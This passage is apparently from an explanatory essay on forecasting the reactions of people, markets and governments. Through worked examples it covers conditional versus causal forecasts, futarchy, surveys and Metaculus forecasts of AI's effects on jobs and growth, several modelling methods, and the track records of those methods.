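| Unchanged | Yes | 0.70 × 0.50 = 35% | 60,000 |
| Unchanged | No | 0.70 × 0.50 = 35% | 50,000 |

The average of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 69,700. The last row is the forecast that holds everything constant, and it has about a one in three chance. A college deciding how many translators to train would learn more from the rows than from the average, since the outcome will probably be 60,000 or fewer.

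The tree also makes it easier to see where people disagree. A critic can accept every number except the 30%, and a few years later both sides can check whether orders doubled. But a tree contains only the reactions that somebody thought of. This one has no branch for clients who stop using translators and send out the software's translations unchecked.

### Why a condition is not a cause

In the same tree, the signature rule raises the number of translators by a fifth whatever clients do. Yet the average number of translators is about 68,800 in the outcomes with the rule and about 70,300 in the outcomes without it. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but someone who compares them to learn whether the rule protects jobs could wrongly conclude that it destroys them.

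The comparison goes wrong because the government mostly adopts the rule when translators are already losing work. Of the 41 percentage points of probability with the rule, 35 come from the branch where orders stay flat. To find the rule's effect, the forecaster has to impose it on both branches without changing the chance that orders double:

0.3 × 120,000 + 0.7 × 60,000 = 78,000

Without the rule, the same calculation gives 65,000, so the rule adds 13,000 jobs.

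Statisticians write P(A|B) for the chance of A in cases where B happens, and P(A|do(B)) for the chance of A if somebody makes B happen. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight applies this distinction to conditional prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and get their money back if the condition is not met. Futarchy is a proposal to choose policies by comparing prices in these markets. Traders might expect a low Tesla share price if the board fires Elon Musk because they think firing him would hurt the company, because they think the board would fire him only if the price had already collapsed, or because they think the firing would reveal a wider feud at the top.

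A conditional forecast can also overstate a policy's expected effect. In *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal*, philh (2024) imagines a law that would raise the chance of some outcome by either three or five percentage points, with equal probability. The president commissions a study to find out which, and signs the law only if the answer is five. If the chance without the law is 5%, the forecast conditional on the law is 10%. Signing the law without the study would give an average chance of 9%.

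Promising to follow the market's advice does not remove the problem. In one of Dynomight's examples, the market chooses which of two coins to flip. A trader is sure that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and the trader thinks there is a 59% chance it is heads. The trader should want the market to choose A but will pay more for a bet on B, because other traders may find out which side B lands on. If it lands on tails, B's price will fall, the market will choose A, and the bet on B will be refunded. A commenter objected that this distorts the choice of winner less than it distorts the prices of options that are unlikely to win. Dynomight and the commenter did not settle the question.

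Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, calls the flaw minor. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, on Overcoming Bias, he suggests letting people with inside information trade, announcing when a decision is about to be made, and making some decisions at random. Random decisions solve the problem, as they do in drug trials, because the choice doesn't depend on other things that affect the outcome. This is practical for a city choosing which of its hundred school districts get a retraining scheme, but hardly for a government deciding whether to pause AI research.

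This mistake is common in forecasts about AI and jobs. Lee (2026), in *Position*, points out that labour shortages and rising wages lead firms to invest in AI. Employment could therefore look healthy where firms adopt the most AI, even if AI reduces employment.

### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

The most detailed conditional forecasts of AI's economic effects come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Respondents gave probabilities to three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all of those that take five days. In the rapid one,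 it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

Respondents then forecast annual US economic growth, first taking everything into account and then assuming the rapid description comes true. The table shows the median forecasts.

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
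|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall growth forecast of 2.5% is close to the recent average of 2.4%. They gave the rapid AI case a 14% probability and forecast 3.3% growth if it happened, which implies growth of about 2.4% in the other cases. This is approximate, because medians don't combine exactly as averages do. The rapid case therefore adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the overall forecast. Someone who saw only the 2.5% could not tell whether the economists thought rapid AI was unlikely or thought it would have little effect on growth.

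Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed less about how fast AI would advance than about what fast AI would do to the economy, which contradicts an earlier argument by the economist Tom Cunningham. The finding suggests that the main dispute is about reactions. However, depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of economists gave an overall forecast too narrow to be consistent with their own forecast for a rapid AI scenario and the probability they gave that scenario.

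The survey does not separate the reactions from one another. The three descriptions cover what AI can do, and the instructions reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay its use. Each growth figure therefore combines forecasts of adoption, politics and much else. Economists wrote about the decades that electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity, and about shortages of power and chips, but they did not give a probability for each. If AI advances rapidly and growth is 2.5%, it will be hard to work out which reaction the economists misjudged.

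In Karger and colleagues' paper, economists expected 55.0% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI advances rapidly, compared with 59.2% if it advances slowly. Among 270 million adults, that gap is about 11 million people, which the paper rounds to 10 million jobs lost to AI. Karger and colleagues warn in a footnote that the gap may not all be caused by AI, because worlds with rapid AI probably differ from worlds with slow AI in other ways. For example, rapid progress is more likely if no war interrupts the supply of chips, and peace is itself good for employment.

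The survey asked directly about the causal effects of policies, telling respondents to estimate each policy's effect in isolation and ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. The median economist thought that a large retraining programme would raise labour force participation in 2030 by one percentage point, or about 2.8 million people, if AI advanced rapidly. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that economists gave the programme only a 10% chance of adoption, so it should add about a tenth of a point to a forecast of what will happen. Questions of this kind avoid the problem with the signature rule, but nobody can score the answers directly, because we can't observe the same world both with and without the policy.

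### Employment with and without better AI

The forecasting platform Metaculus publishes continuously updated predictions about American jobs in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. Anyone who signs up can contribute forecasts, and so do five professionals, who have to explain their reasoning. These were Metaculus' median forecasts on 5 December 2026 for the change in total US employment between 2025 and 2035.

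| Condition | Median change | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.2% | 61 |
| The economy grows | −1.2% | 41 |
| AI stops improving on benchmarks | +0.7% | 48 |

For comparison, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3% over roughly the same decade.

The difference between the first and last rows, 2.9% of jobs or between four and five million, reflects more than the effect of further AI progress, because whatever makes AI stagnate can also affect employment. Under Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be*, the question about stagnating benchmarks, forecasters listed economic crashes and a fall in the value of technology companies among their factors. Under Metaculus' *US employment change vs 2025 given stagnant AI funding?*, they drew a parallel with the dot-com bubble. If AI stagnates because investors panic, the panic also reduces employment,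 and the 2.9 points understate how many jobs AI progress would eliminate. The groups of forecasters also differed from one question to the next, which could shift the gap in either direction.

The condition that the economy grows has a similar problem. Metaculus added it to remove the effect of ordinary recessions, but it also removes recessions that AI causes.

These forecasts include reactions that exposure scores leave out. Teachers score high on exposure to AI, but forecasters expect their number to fall by only about 3% by 2035, partly because parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. In the first round, described in Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, forecasters expected the number of teachers to grow. They are far less sure about software developers. The median forecast is a fall of 10%, and the middle half of the combined forecast runs from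 a fall of 32% to a rise of 5%.

### Three models with a feedback step

A model can calculate reactions that people would otherwise have to guess. *General-equilibrium* models do this for markets. An economist enters what each industry produces, how readily buyers switch between products and how easily workers change jobs. The computer then adjusts prices and wages until supply equals demand in every market at once.

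For example, suppose an economy has 50 programmers and 50 carers, each of whom produces one unit, and customers want equal amounts of software and care. AI then makes each programmer three times as productive. If nobody changes jobs, the economy produces 150 units of software and 50 of care, which is twice the old output at the old prices. But that is more software than customers want, so its price falls, programmers' pay falls, and some programmers retrain as carers until 25 people write software and 75 provide care. The economy then produces 75 units of each, so output rises by 50% instead of 100%. Even if programmers became infinitely productive and almost everyone moved into care, the economy could provide at most 100 units of care, so output could never more than double.

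Economists call this drag from the slower industry Baumol's cost disease. Karger and colleagues cite a general-equilibrium study by Filippucci, Gal and Schief that includes it and still finds that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That is several times Acemoglu's estimate, so including more feedback does not necessarily lower a forecast. The standard models are weak because they compare the economy before the change with the economy after everyone has adjusted, and leave out the years in between, which may be all that matters to a 55-year-old programmer.

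Epidemic models can include caution in a similar way. In the basic version, each infected person infects a fixed number of others, R₀, until immunity builds up. A modeller can make that number fall as deaths rise:

R = R₀ / (1 + D/d)

Here D is the number of deaths a day, and d is the number at which people halve their risky contacts. With R₀ = 2.5 and d = 100, R falls to 1 when D reaches 150, so the epidemic tends to settle at about 150 deaths a day instead of rising to a high peak. If a new drug halves the risk of dying, people see fewer deaths and relax, infections double, and deaths return to 150 a day. The drug would still save many lives, because immunity would build up about twice as fast and the epidemic would end sooner, but anyone who watched only the daily figure would miss this benefit.

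The model works badly when people react late. Deaths follow infections by about three weeks. If infections double every five days and people change nothing until deaths reach 100 a day, infections will already have doubled four times in the previous 20 days, and deaths will climb towards 1,600 a day. Nobody knows d at the start of an epidemic, and it changes as people get tired of staying at home.

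Adversarial risk analysis includes the attacker's reaction to the defences. The analyst lists what the attacker might want, gives each possibility a probability, and works out which attack each kind of attacker would choose against each possible defence.

In the earlier example of the theatre and the museum, every attacker looked for the most casualties, so partial protection of both buildings (600 people hurt at either) was better than heavy protection of the theatre (100 hurt there, 800 at the museum). But suppose only 50% of possible attackers think that way. Another 30% want to hit the theatre for its symbolism, and 20% want the theatre but give up if it is heavily guarded. Protecting the theatre then leaves an average of

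0.5 × 800 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 430

people hurt, which is better than 600. The answer switches back if more than about 73% of attackers look for the most casualties and the rest keep the same proportions. A government is unlikely to know that percentage, but it does learn which fact its plan depends on. The method fails if the attacker has an option that is not on the list, such as the railway station. It also gets complicated when attackers try to predict the defender's analysis.

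### One question about AI trading, three answers

The size of a predicted effect can depend on how many rounds of reaction the model includes. In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Shimao (2026) asks whether better AI makes share prices more informative. In Shimao's model, all investors see a public record of past prices and company results, and each also has a private clue, such as an unexpectedly full order book at a supplier. Better AI finds more patterns in the public record.

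An investor's response to a private clue is

β / (γv)

where β is how much the clue changes the investor's forecast, v is the uncertainty that remains, and γ is the investor's caution about risk. If the AI can already infer strong sales from public reports, the supplier's order book adds less, and β falls. Uncertainty falls too, which encourages larger trades, but Shimao proves that under the model's assumptions the net response to the clue still falls when investors first use the AI. Less private information then reaches the price.

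How much less depends on who has had time to react.

1. **Others' behaviour fixed.** The new algorithm trades for the first time in a market where every investor's algorithm learned from the old prices. The precision with which prices reveal new information drops from 2.47 to 2.26.
2. **Prices adjusting.** The changed prices enter the public record, so all the algorithms receive different data and make different forecasts, although nobody has retrained them.
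3. **Everyone relearning.** Investors retrain their algorithms on the changed market, and precision falls to 2.07. The loss is larger than when the algorithms stay frozen.

A forecaster who considered only the first trade would predict just over half of the eventual fall. In one of Shimao's examples, much of the additional loss comes from investors who never bought the better AI but retrained their old algorithms on prices that others had changed.

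In the model, an early buyer of advanced AI makes a profit of 0.0233 model units from the upgrade. Once advanced AI is widespread, the profit from upgrading falls to 0.0102, because prices already reflect much of what the AI would find. A software company that multiplied the early buyer's profit by the number of investors would therefore estimate the upgrade's value to them at more than twice the correct figure. Investors with weak tools learn about 36% more from prices once advanced AI is widespread than they did before it spread.

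These numbers come from a simulated market. Experiments with trained neural networks gave similar results, but the networks' behaviour kept drifting as they retrained on fresh data, so there may be no final state to forecast. In a narrower test outside the simulations, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol changed its forecast about 6% less than the older GPT-5.2 did when given the same hypothetical private estimate of a company's earnings. This supports the idea that better AI relies less on private clues, but it does not test what happens when a whole market retrains.

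### Cross-impact analysis

Forecasters tried to account for reactions long before they had models like these. In the 1960s, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed *cross-impact analysis*, in which experts list possible events, give each a probability, and judge how much each event would raise or lower the chance of the others. A computer then simulates the list thousands of times, randomly selecting whether each event happens and adjusting the probabilities of the rest.

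Say that experts give a serious AI accident a 20% chance and a licensing law a 30% chance, and think that an accident would multiply the odds of the law by four. After an accident, the law's chance rises from 30% to about 63%. If the computer decides on the accident first, the law passes in

0.2 × 63% + 0.8 × 30% ≈ 37%

of runs, although the experts said 30%. They had probably allowed for accidents already, in which case the computer has counted them twice. To be consistent, the experts would have to lower the chance of the law without an accident to about 22%.

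The method's main use is finding such contradictions. It needs many judgements, 90 for just ten events. It also usually treats events in pairs, so it misses combinations of three, such as an accident that leads to a law only if an election is near.

### Who predicted the telephone?

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead studied forecasts whose outcomes were known. In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), he collected predictions made from the telephone's invention in 1876 until 1940 about its effects on society, and compared them with what happened.

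People who were building telephone businesses made the best forecasts, among them Alexander Graham Bell and Theodore Vail, who ran the Bell company. Pool thought this was because they had to consider the technology and the market together. They had to ask not only whether a call was possible, as an engineer would, but also who would pay for it and what those people would use instead. In 1878, when many telephones still linked only two fixed points, Bell described to investors a network in which wires ran from homes and shops to a central office that could connect any two of them. The following year William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee that Britain had less need of telephones than America because it had plenty of messenger boys. This was a fair description of Britain in 1879, but it would stay true only while boys' labour was cheap.

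Pool's result supports including reactions in forecasts, with two reservations. As Pool recognised, Bell and Vail could help make their own forecasts come true, which an outside observer cannot do. He also studied an invention that succeeded, and inventors whose products failed may have analysed their markets just as carefully.

The telephone's effect on cities was especially hard to predict because the telephone let managers leave the factory for an office tower downtown, but also let families and firms move out to the suburbs. Someone who correctly predicted only one of these reactions could still have been wrong about the overall effect on the city.

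### Which methods have a record?

Hardly any dated forecasts made with adversarial risk analysis or cross-impact analysis have been scored against outcomes. These methods are useful for showing that a plan depends on a doubtful assumption, but their users can't show that the resulting probabilities are accurate. Simulated interaction has a better record, but it covers only eight conflicts.

General-equilibrium models did poorly in one famous test of their predictions. In 2005 the economist Timothy Kehoe compared models' predictions for the North American Free Trade Agreement, which took effect in 1994, with the trade that followed. The models had greatly underestimated how much trade would grow. One reason is that such models mostly scale up existing trade, so if nobody trades a product, the predicted trade in it stays at zero however far tariffs fall. A model of AI's effects would have the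 same weakness if it left out industries that don't exist yet.

Epidemic forecasts have a larger record. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored forecasts of American Covid-19 deaths that many teams had made using a variety of methods. Two thirds of the models beat a baseline that carried the latest weekly number forward. Errors were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead, and 20 weeks is roughly long enough for people and governments to change course.

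Metaculus has a long record too, and reports that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But it acknowledges that its labour questions run longer than most questions it has scored. A conditional question also gets a score only if its condition comes true, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about what would happen if AI stagnates and never find out.

Forecasts of AGI, in the looser sense of AI that can do most valuable work as well as people, have an even thinner track record. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted largely by language models under human direction, found that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking its methods. In the large expert survey they discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047, but the median date for the full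 automation of labour is 2116. Slow adoption could explain part of this 69-year gap, but some of it probably reflects the questions' wording, since Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can move answers by 10 to 15 years.

They recommend more conditional questions, because an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular decision would change that chance. Officials do need to know this, but they can't learn it from an ordinary conditional forecast either if the decision is itself a response to events. The question has to specify that the government acts regardless of circumstances, as the survey of economists did for its policies.

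### When a trend is enough

A simple trend can be more accurate than a model of reactions because past reactions are already in the data. Suppose attempts at card fraud have grown by 40% a year, while better defences have cut the share that succeed by 25% a year. Losses have grown by 5% a year, since 1.4 × 0.75 = 1.05. A forecaster who extends the trend in losses for three years predicts a rise of 16%, without needing to know anything about defences. A forecaster who extends the trend in attempts and holds defences constant predicts a rise of 174%.

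Exchange rates are the classic case. In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested leading economic models of exchange rates against a forecast of no change. The models did no better over periods of up to a year, even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual later values of interest rates and the other inputs. Traders had already reacted to most of what the models contained. The economists who expect American growth to stay near 2.5% rely on similar logic, because the long-run trend includes the economy's adjustment to electricity, cars and computers.

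The trend fails as a forecast when only one side speeds up. If AI makes fraud attempts double every year while defences improve at the old rate, losses grow by 50% a year, and the old figure of 5% no longer applies. Bank tellers are a real example. Their decades of steady employment included the reaction to cash machines but not the reaction to phones. It also matters which trend a forecaster extends. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and investment are informative about future AI, but those trends cover only the technology and its funding and don't include reactions from the people it affects.

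A forecaster who relies on a trend can decide in advance what would justify abandoning it. For example, Sarma and colleagues propose that people who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI completes several-week software projects on its own, or if it largely automates more than half of AI research.
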